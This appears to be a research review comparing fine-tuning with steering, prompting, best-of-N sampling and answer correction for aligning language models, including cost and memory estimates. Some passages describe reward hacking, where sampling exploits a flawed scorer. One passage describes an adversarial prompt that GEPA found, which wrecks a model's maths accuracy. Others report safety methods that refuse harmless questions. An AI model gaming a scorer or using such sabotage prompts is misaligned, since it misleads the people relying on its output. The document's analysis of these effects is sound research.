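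GPT-4.1 both scored the first answers and judged the final ones, so SDA may partly have adapted to this judge's preferences. The instruction alone might also account for much of the gain. The experiment that isolates SDA's components doesn't test this, because it compares SDA with a model "without any alignment" rather than one with the instruction in its prompt. Xia and Deng's main experiments include no test of general knowledge and no fine-tuned version of the same model, so they provide little evidence on whether SDA avoids forgetting.

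### Finding and adding a direction

Activation steering changes the model's computation before it reaches the logits. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which make up its internal state. Many traits, including truthfulness and refusal, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. A simple way to find a direction is to average the states for text that shows the trait, do the same for text that does not, and subtract:

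$$w=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha w$$

Suppose a state has two numbers, and its average is (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 1) for dishonest ones. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. Steering with a strength $\alpha$ of 4 changes a state of (2, 5) to (6, 5), and the later layers use the new numbers. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says steering appeals to people with few resources because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little computation when the model runs.

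In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. They tried to make the models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Each concept came with 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. A language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. The table averages the scores over the two layers tested in each model.

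| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to the internal state) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin on the larger model, and the simplest form of steering did far worse than any form of fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, came close to LoRA, but it learns its direction from gradients computed through the frozen model. It therefore needs more powerful hardware than subtracting averages, which only requires running the model.

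A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks internal states into many features, each with its own direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated steering with these features. When they selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, the method scored close to LoRA. A poor result can therefore come from choosing the wrong direction rather than from steering itself.

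For every steering method in AxBench, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instructions. A team using steering therefore has to trade the desired trait against answer quality, as with fine-tuning, but it can adjust the balance at any time. AxBench does not measure whether steered models still get facts right, and making a model mention a bridge is quite different from aligning it with human values.

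### Knowledge damage with the weights unchanged

Steering can damage answers for much the same reason that training can. The model uses the same internal numbers for many purposes, so a direction chosen for one trait may also affect others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, strengthening one behaviour could strengthen a second, even though strengthening the second weakened the first. Similarity between the directions explained at most 23 per cent of these effects, so a team can't rule out damage by checking that two directions are dissimilar.

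Tests of knowledge have given mixed results. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models on MMLU and TriviaQA with various steering directions and strengths. The largest changes in accuracy were typically below 5 per cent, and the paper concludes that steering preserves general capabilities. However, one model scored only 22 per cent on MMLU without steering, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so MMLU could hardly have detected a loss in that model. The TriviaQA results are better evidence because its questions have no options to guess from.

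Much larger losses also occur. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty with StTP lowered its MMLU score by 16. StTP changes the model's internal states when they fall on the wrong side of a boundary for honesty. In this model even neutral text fell on the wrong side, so StTP steered the model strongly on harmless questions that needed no steering. StTP largely preserved general ability when the target was compassion. A second method, SwFC, lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, and the scores collapsed at high steering strengths.

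The way a method changes the state also matters. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the state within a chosen plane instead of adding a vector to it. Accuracy on a set of shortened benchmarks mostly held steady at every angle and sometimes improved. Smaller models were more vulnerable, and at some angles their scores fell on every test. Some of the apparent losses came from formatting, because on school mathematics the model often reached the correct answer but did not present it in the format the scoring program required.

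Multiple-choice tests may miss some damage. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) studies steering in models whose weights have been compressed to fit on smaller hardware. It relies mainly on GSM8K, a maths test, and treats the multiple-choice test MMLU as "dose-blind", meaning its score does not reflect how strongly the model is steered. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, whereas a maths solution runs to many tokens, any of which steering can disturb.

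### Persona vectors

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors applied steering to undesirable traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). A team can subtract the vector for such a trait while the model generates text, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning tends to build less of it into the weights. Two of the researchers later recommended this second approach, called preventative steering, because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. However, a team that cannot fine-tune the model cannot use it.

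In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on two Qwen models and one Llama model. Subtracting the vectors during generation kept the traits below 6 per cent, and the answers generally remained coherent, except with the hallucination vector in Llama 3.1 8B, where coherence fell to 40 per cent at the greatest strength. Many of those answers would have been useless, even though the weights were unchanged. Tang and colleagues did not measure MMLU here, so we can't tell from their results whether the model lost facts or its text broke down in general.

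With preventative steering, the MMLU score never varied by more than 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, but safety changed far more. Fine-tuning on data that encouraged hallucination also weakened the models' refusals. At the greatest strength, preventative steering reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B, while at least 70 per cent of the hallucination trait remained in every model. With the sycophancy vector, some safety results improved and others worsened, and one measure of harmful compliance in Llama rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each result comes from a single run, but the models' behaviour clearly changed even when the MMLU score stayed steady.

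### Steering and fine-tuning on the same model

A fair test of Pan and colleagues' claim would align one model both ways to the same degree and compare how many facts each version gets right. Neither the comparison of GenARM with DPO nor AxBench tested knowledge. Tang and colleagues started one of their two approaches from an original model and the other from a fine-tuned one, and could not bring them to equal levels of the trait.

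*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, although its goal was better reasoning. The models had to judge whether an argument was logically valid, regardless of how believable its conclusion was. The scores combine accuracy with a penalty for being swayed by believability.

| Model and method | English | Languages with much training data | Languages with little training data |
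|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, steering | 95.0 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 98.6 | 84.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, steering | 98.3 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 98.8 | 93.4 | 77.0 |

Steering nearly matched SFT in most of these comparisons, even though it trains nothing. The models also remained fluent at the steering strengths that worked best. Steering helped them ignore what an argument was about, but suppressing that content also sharply reduced their performance on tasks that required factual knowledge. Formal logic was often more resilient. A team could avoid much of this harm by steering only when a question calls for formal reasoning, which is easier than switching between two sets of weights. This solution works less well for alignment, because people usually want a model to be honest and safe in the same answers that contain its facts.

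## Tests of alternatives that need only text in and text out

Customers of a closed model can't steer its internal state and often can't adjust its token scores, but they can change the prompt, ask for several answers and keep the best one, or have another model correct an answer before anyone reads it. These methods can't erase knowledge stored in the weights, but they can keep a user from getting the right answer if the prompt distracts the model or the scorer ranks a wrong reply highest.

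### Aligning a base model with three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much alignment training changes a model's choice of words. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 instructions, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base version the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the aligned model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. Most of the remaining tokens expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two models usually agreed on the words that carried facts, and differed less as an answer went on.

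This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but the method would miss modest forgetting. A 200-token answer that gives the wrong year may differ from a correct one in a single token, and if the base model ranked the wrong year second, the analysis would count it as a near match. The base model also receives as input everything the aligned model has already written, including the opening words of a refusal.

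If alignment mostly changes style, a prompt might be enough to produce that style. Lin and colleagues designed one called URIAL, which starts with general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, getting a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and torturing a friend who stole money. The answers open warmly, use numbered points where these fit and end with a short summary. The answer about torture explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a server can process it once and store the result for reuse.

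GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary instructions on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful instructions on safety. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the average covers all six qualities.

| Base model | Average with URIAL | Average of aligned version | Factuality with URIAL | Factuality of aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
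| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.65 | 4.54 |

With a plain template and no examples, the two Llama models averaged only 2.90 and 3.33, so the prompt made a large difference. The factuality scores for Mistral and the larger Llama are consistent with fine-tuning having damaged their knowledge, but a grader can also mistake a fuller or more confident answer for a more accurate one. Lin and colleagues use individual examples to support the idea of forgetting. In one, Mistral with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta, while the fine-tuned version answered that the name had not changed. They also cite a study in which SFT on machine-written instructions lowered the MMLU score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from 42.5 to 30.3. They still expect coding, mathematics and interactive agents to need fine-tuning.

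### How well the result held up

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using MT-Bench. In this test, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10.

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, aligned version | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, aligned version |
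|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat alignment training only on first replies, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. It trailed alignment training by much more with Llama 3 than with Llama 2, perhaps because Meta's alignment training had improved. Second replies were weak partly because URIAL's examples stop after one exchange. Extending them to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on second replies to 6.44, still well below the aligned version's score.

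Decoding settings also explain part of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues always picked the most probable token, and their code penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 model scored 6.61 on first replies, against 7.00 with URIAL. The written rules in the prompt had no clear effect. The style and content of the example answers mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the answers so that each followed the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04.

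Most small teams could not reproduce Meta's alignment training, so it is more useful to know how they should use a few good examples. Zhao and colleagues compared putting examples in the prompt with using the same examples for SFT. On first replies, the two methods worked about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples, but beyond that only SFT kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting at 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. On second replies, SFT did better with both models, even though none of the training examples contained a second exchange. The experiments did not test safety or recall of facts, so they can't show whether prompting preserved knowledge that SFT lost.

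URIAL's result also doesn't transfer directly to closed models, because providers usually sell models they have already aligned. Zhao and colleagues could test the base version of GPT-4 only because OpenAI gave them access through a research programme. Ordinary customers can't use a prompt in place of the provider's fine-tuning, and a prompt can't restore facts that the fine-tuning erased. They can, however, use a prompt to avoid a second round of fine-tuning.

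### Letting a model improve the prompt

Writing a good prompt by hand takes many attempts. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *GEPA*, automates the work. It begins with a simple prompt and repeats a loop:

1. It picks one of the prompts found so far and runs the model with it on a few training tasks.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program.
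3. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on those few tasks, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to the collection.

GEPA chooses which prompt to build on from those that score highest on at least one validation task, and more often chooses prompts that lead on many tasks. A prompt that solves an unusual problem can therefore influence later versions even if its average score is not the best. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

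The main experiment compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 trials (attempts at a task) for every row.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Trials used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
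| PUPA (delegating work without exposing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored 54.9 on average and GRPO 48.9. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer trials than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 trials. Its full runs averaged 3,936 trials per task, about a sixth of GRPO's number, and most of those were used for validation. GRPO might have done better with more trials, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands.

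The largest gains came on tasks that a few sentences can explain. For HotpotQA, a prompt GEPA wrote for another model includes the instruction to use the second search to find what the first one missed, not to repeat the question. GRPO has to learn such a rule from scores alone. Competition mathematics probably has fewer rules of this kind, and GRPO gained almost 11 points there, compared with 5 for GEPA.

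GEPA also works on closed models, because it needs only their text output. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2, and prompts GEPA developed entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0. A team could therefore search for prompts on a cheap open-weight model and use them on a closed one.

These tests measure success at tasks. PUPA comes closest to alignment because it concerns users' privacy, and GEPA did well on it, but no test covered honesty, refusals or whether the new prompt made the model worse at anything else. A prompt can make a model worse. A variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 36.9 to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. They found one that adds remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to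 a normal instruction. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, although the model had lost no knowledge. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

### Learning lessons instead of weights

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares several answers to the same question, as GRPO does, but without training the model. For each practice problem, the model writes a group of answers. If some succeed and others fail, the model summarises them, explains the difference and writes a short lesson. It then adds the lesson to a list, or uses it to change or delete an earlier one. The finished list goes into the prompt for new problems.

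The test used 100 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem and three passes through the set. With a tool for running code, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model, improved from 80.0 to 82.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 67.9 to 73.3 per cent on AIME 2025. Attempting the problems mattered, because lessons the model wrote without doing so did not help.

The paper reports that this beats reinforcement learning on models with 32 billion parameters, at a learning cost of about $18 against $10,000 or more. But the much larger DeepSeek model already beat those trained models before it had learned a single lesson. The results for models of similar size look very different:

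| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, untrained | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reinforcement learning (ReTool) | 67.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, no lessons | 29.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, with lessons | 33.5 | 25.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 37 points on AIME 2024, while the lessons added about 4. The evidence therefore supports using a stronger frozen model if one is available, but not replacing training with written lessons on the same model. The low learning cost also excludes the extra text that the model must process with every later query, so the saving depends on the number of queries.

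ReTool, which was trained on mathematics, showed a sign of forgetting when it scored 18.3 per cent on web searches, compared with 31.9 for the untrained model. It may have become worse at searching without losing any facts, but nobody tested this. The frozen DeepSeek model avoids the loss because a user can load one list of lessons for mathematics and another for searching. Cai and colleagues also report that lessons lowered the web-search score of another model, QwQ-32B, from 27.5 to 25.5 per cent, and they conclude that the method needs a capable model. However, that drop amounts to one question out of 51.

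As with GEPA, the tests reward correct answers. To use the method for alignment, a team would need to score good behaviour as reliably as it can check the answer to a mathematics problem.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N also needs such a score, to pick one of the model's N answers. The user always receives an answer the model wrote, which limits how far the results can drift from its normal behaviour.

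Rank all possible answers to a prompt from worst to best by the scorer's rating, and let $u$ be an answer's position between 0 and 1. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of N has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which piles up near 1. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the original model is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

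For N = 8, the formula gives 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound for language models, because a model can write the same answer more than once. Many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two possible answers, each with a probability of a half, best-of-8 returns the worse one only once in 256 times. The divergence is then about 0.67 nats, and it never exceeds about 0.69 however large N becomes.

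The bound holds for every prompt. This is an advantage over RLHF, whose penalty limits the average divergence on the training prompts and may do little to limit it on others. But a bound of 1.2 nats guarantees little about accuracy, because even the tighter form of the *TMS* theorem allows accuracy to change by up to about 77 percentage points at that divergence.

The choice of scorer can change best-of-8 accuracy without any change in the model's knowledge. Suppose a model gives the right birthplace 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. With a scorer that always recognises the right answer, best-of-8 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With a scorer that always prefers a wrong answer, it is right only if all eight attempts are right, which happens 1.7 per cent of the time.

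### When more answers make things worse

Real scorers fall between these extremes, and a larger N gives their mistakes more influence. With N = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1 per cent of the scorer's ranking. A scorer can be accurate on average and still be wrong about this small group, for instance by overrating a rare kind of confident but nonsensical answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this failure as the point beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

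Researchers have known for years that best-of-N sampling can exploit flaws in the reward model that scores its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained weaker ones to imitate it. Best-of-N improved the answers at a lower KL divergence from the original model than reinforcement learning did, but it also began to exploit the scorer's flaws at a lower divergence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that answer quality rose and then fell as N grew, and proposed a more cautious selection rule under which quality kept improving.

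It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how large the scorer's errors can get. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the quality of the answer, sampling more answers never hurts. If extreme errors are common enough, very high scores eventually stop indicating quality, and best-of-N ends up no better than picking at random. It can end up worse than random when the largest errors occur on bad answers.

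They then tested four reward models on 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets. When the reward models were given the question, none caused a statistically clear decline in accuracy. In one clear failure, a reward model based on Tülu was given the MATH-500 answers without the questions, and accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. In a wider set of public data, with up to 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. That set includes MMLU-Pro, which partly tests knowledge, so modest values of N do not seem to do widespread harm there. The result may not carry over to style and safety, which have no answer key.

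Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a limit that comes from the scorer's training data. In their model, true quality varies between answers as a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain over a random answer can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the scorer and $p$ is the share of answers in the whole collection that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-8, with $K$ at most 1.2, the ceiling is about 1.55 standard deviations. Raising N lifts the ceiling only until $K$ reaches the second term, and after that the scorer simply lacks the information to choose better. Because of the logarithm, even ten times as many comparisons raise this limit only a little. Experiments with scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fitted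 the predicted curve closely, although a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people.

A team should therefore choose N by checking the selected answers against ones that people have marked, and stop raising N when the selected answers stop improving. Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that an improvement up to N = 32 will continue at higher values.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

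Best-of-N can't help if all N answers are bad. Aligner, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites the answer instead. According to Pan and colleagues, it trains a separate model, the corrector, to learn the difference between an original answer and a more helpful and harmless version. The main model answers first, and the corrector then revises the text. One corrector can serve several main models, including closed ones.

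Pan and colleagues list Aligner among training-free methods, although it requires collecting corrected answers and training a corrector. It avoids training the main model, which may be far larger, but this only partly protects the model's knowledge. The corrector can write something the main model would never have written, so the KL bound for best-of-N doesn't apply. A small corrector that knows less than the main model may replace a correct but unfamiliar fact with a familiar mistake. To find out whether this happens, a team would have to grade the same factual answers before and after correction.

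### Four methods on one model

Pan and colleagues claim in their survey that such methods preserve knowledge better than fine-tuning. Their own experiment is the closest the survey comes to testing this. They applied four methods to Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023. The AdvBench and SafeEdit figures are the percentages of safe responses to 456 openly harmful requests and to 500 that use tricks to get past a model's defences, respectively. The last column gives the percentage of 753 harmless questions from TruthfulQA that the model refused.

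| Method | Where it acts | AdvBench, safe | SafeEdit, safe | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8 | 37.6 | 5.1 |
| SafeDecoding | labelled as fine-tuning | 100.0 | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| URIAL | prompt | 99.3 | 66.6 | 15.9 |
| SCANS | internal state (activation steering) | 99.3 | 97.8 | 0.8 |
| RA-LLM | text, with a check on the request | 100.0 | 98.0 | 36.1 |

The methods' results on AdvBench differ by at most three requests, too few to separate them. On SafeEdit, URIAL blocked many more attacks than the unmodified model but refused three times as many harmless questions. A customer of a closed model might get a similar result, because the test applied URIAL's prompt to a model that its maker had already aligned. RA-LLM, which drops random parts of a request to disrupt attacks, blocked nearly all of them but refused more than a third of the harmless questions. SCANS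 did best overall, but it needs access to the weights.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the refusals in the last column that fine-tuning impairs knowledge the most, but a model that refuses may still know the answer. They counted refusals by searching for typical refusal words, so they may have included answers that apologise and then give the facts. They name MMLU as a suitable test of general knowledge but did not run it.

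SafeDecoding is also a poor choice of fine-tuning baseline. Its full title describes it as a defence "via Safety-Aware Decoding", so it also changes how the model picks its words, and its 54 per cent refusal rate may come from that step. The table has no row for adding ordinary SFT or DPO to the chat model. The unmodified chat model in the top row was aligned by fine-tuning alone, and it refused only 5 per cent of the harmless questions, fewer than it did with either of the methods that need only text.

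## Cost calculations: when retraining is the dearer choice

Pan and colleagues also object that fine-tuning requires too much computation. Retraining costs money up front, whereas a longer prompt or extra samples cost little up front but make every answer more expensive. Which option costs more depends largely on how many requests the model will handle. A team that trains on its own machines also needs enough memory to hold the model.

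### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted the bytes of memory needed for each parameter when training with Adam, a standard optimiser. The table applies their count to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| What the processors store | Bytes per parameter | Total for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit form | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
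| Weights in 32-bit form | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The model computes with the 16-bit weights because processors handle them faster. Training needs the more precise copy because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight. Adam uses the first running average to give its updates momentum and the second to set the size of each weight's step.

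The total leaves out activations, which have to stay in memory until training has computed the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, trained on batches of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens each, needs about 60 GB for activations, on top of 24 GB for the items in the table. Discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

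*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the figure of 16 bytes per parameter, but other papers report less. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives more than 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, or about 7 bytes per parameter. At these rates, a 70-billion-parameter model would need 840 GB or 480 GB. One way to get below 16 bytes is to store the optimiser's numbers less precisely.

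Even the lowest of these figures exceeds the memory of one ordinary data-centre processor. Rajbhandari and colleagues' ZeRO method splits the stored numbers across many processors. Sixteen processors with 80 GB each would hold 70 GB apiece, leaving 10 GB on each for activations. RLHF needs still more memory because its KL penalty compares the model with a frozen copy, which takes another 140 GB.

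### What LoRA and compression save

Running the model without training it takes about 140 GB for the 16-bit weights, plus some working memory. LoRA needs the same frozen weights and about 16 bytes for each parameter it trains. Dettmers and colleagues say it is common for adapters to have 0.2 per cent as many parameters as the model. For this model, that is 140 million parameters, which take 2.2 GB and bring the total to about 142 GB before activations. RLHF with LoRA needs no separate frozen copy of the model, because the team can switch the adapters off to recover the original.

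QLoRA stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, which reduces the memory for the weights from 140 GB to 35 GB. It also stores a scaling constant for every block of 64 weights. At 32 bits each, these constants would add 4.4 GB, but QLoRA compresses them to 1.1 GB. With the same adapters, the total is about 38 GB before activations. Dettmers and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model this way in 24 hours on one processor.

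Shrinking the adapters further saves little memory. When Dettmers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapters took up 26 MB, the gradients for the layers' inputs 567 MB, and the compressed model 5,048 MB.

LoRA saves less computation than memory. Full fine-tuning involves three main computations of roughly equal size: running the model, computing gradients for each layer's inputs and computing gradients for the weights. LoRA avoids nearly all of the third. This is consistent with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to training with adapters, which gives LoRA's computation as about 67 per cent of that of full fine-tuning.

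Limited memory is a strong reason to choose an alternative over full fine-tuning, but a weak reason to choose one over LoRA. Proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter models takes about 168 GB of memory at 16 bits, which is more than LoRA needs before counting activations. A team that can run the large model can often train adapters for it as well.

### The break-even point

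Let *F* be the one-off cost of retraining, including data, training and testing. Let *a* be the extra cost per request of the alternative, and *h* the extra cost per request of hosting the tuned model. After *n* requests, retraining has cost *F* + *hn* and the alternative *an*. Retraining is cheaper once

$$n>\frac{F}{a-h}$$

provided that *a* is greater than *h*. Otherwise it never recovers its cost.

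Suppose *F* is $5,000 and *h* is zero. A prompt of 2,000 tokens at $0.50 per million tokens adds $0.001 to each request, so retraining breaks even after 5 million requests. Best-of-8 needs seven extra samples per request at $0.002 each, which adds $0.014, so retraining breaks even after about 357,000 requests.

At 1,000 requests a day, the team would need almost 14 years to recover the cost of replacing the prompt, but less than a year to recover the cost of replacing best-of-8. Many organisations cannot increase their number of requests to recover the cost sooner. Huang (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Efficiency*, points out that a hospital cannot process more medical records than it has patients.

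### Current prices and reused prompts

Providers charge less for a prompt they have recently processed, because they can store and reuse some of the computation. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave these standard prices in November 2026. The last three columns show how many requests retraining would need to break even if *F* is still $5,000 and *h* is still zero. The final column assumes 500-token answers and excludes the cost of reading the question again and scoring the answers.

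| Model | Dollars per million tokens (input / reused input / output) | 2,000-token prompt | Same prompt, reused | Seven extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.50 | 25 million | 250 million | 2.9 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1 / 0.05 / 5 | 2.5 million | 50 million | 286,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 0.10 / 10 | 1.25 million | 25 million | 143,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 1 / 50 | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 29,000 |

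The discount makes a fixed prompt very hard to beat on cost, but it does little for best-of-N, where most of the cost comes from generating new answers. A team that relies on best-of-N therefore has more reason to consider training, and it can train on the highest-scoring answers, as Lin and colleagues did.

The discount also depends on how often requests arrive, because OpenAI charges for storing a prompt. For Sol, storage costs $2.50 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $5 for 12 hours. If the storage charge replaces the ordinary input price, storing the 2,000-token prompt for half an hour costs $0.005 and each reuse costs $0.0002. At ten requests per half-hour, the prompt costs an average of $0.00068 per request, and retraining breaks even after about 7.4 million requests. At one request per half-hour, 30-minute storage would cost more than sending the prompt again each time, but 12-hour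 storage would lower the average to about $0.0006.

Hosting a fine-tuned model can add more to the bill than removing a long prompt saves. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 model. PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) lists $2 and $8 for the ordinary model. If the question and answer are 500 tokens each, the fine-tuned model costs $0.0025 more per request (*h*). A 2,000-token prompt on the ordinary model adds $0.004 per request (*a*), so retraining would break even after 3.3 million requests. If the team reuses the prompt at $0.50 per million tokens, *a* falls to $0.001, which is less than *h*, and retraining never pays for itself.

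The calculation is hypothetical for the four models in the table because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning on them. A team would have to train a different model, probably an open-weight one, and *h*, which could be negative, would then be the whole difference in running cost between the two models.

If the tuned model runs on a rented processor, *h* depends on the number of requests. At an assumed $3 an hour, one processor costs about $2,190 a month whether anyone uses it. With 30,000 requests a month, that is about 7 cents each, far more than any of the prompts above cost. Sharing one copy of the base model among many adapters reduces the expense. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 GB of storage, against 35 TB for 100 full copies.

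### Where the one-off cost comes from

Very little of the $5,000 needs to be spent on computation. OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so three passes through 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $75. Together AI's *How to train your own Jev for $17* (2026) advertises a lower price for fine-tuning a classifier with 4 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab has also cut the price of its training service, but when computation is such a small part of *F*, further cuts barely change the break-even point.

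The rest of the cost is staff time. Huang notes that even LoRA requires carefully selecting data and training several times, and suggests measuring the cost of adopting a method in weeks of engineers' time. If the training weakens the model's alignment, repairing it may take another training stage. A few weeks of a specialist's time could easily bring *F* to $50,000, which would multiply every break-even figure in the table by ten.

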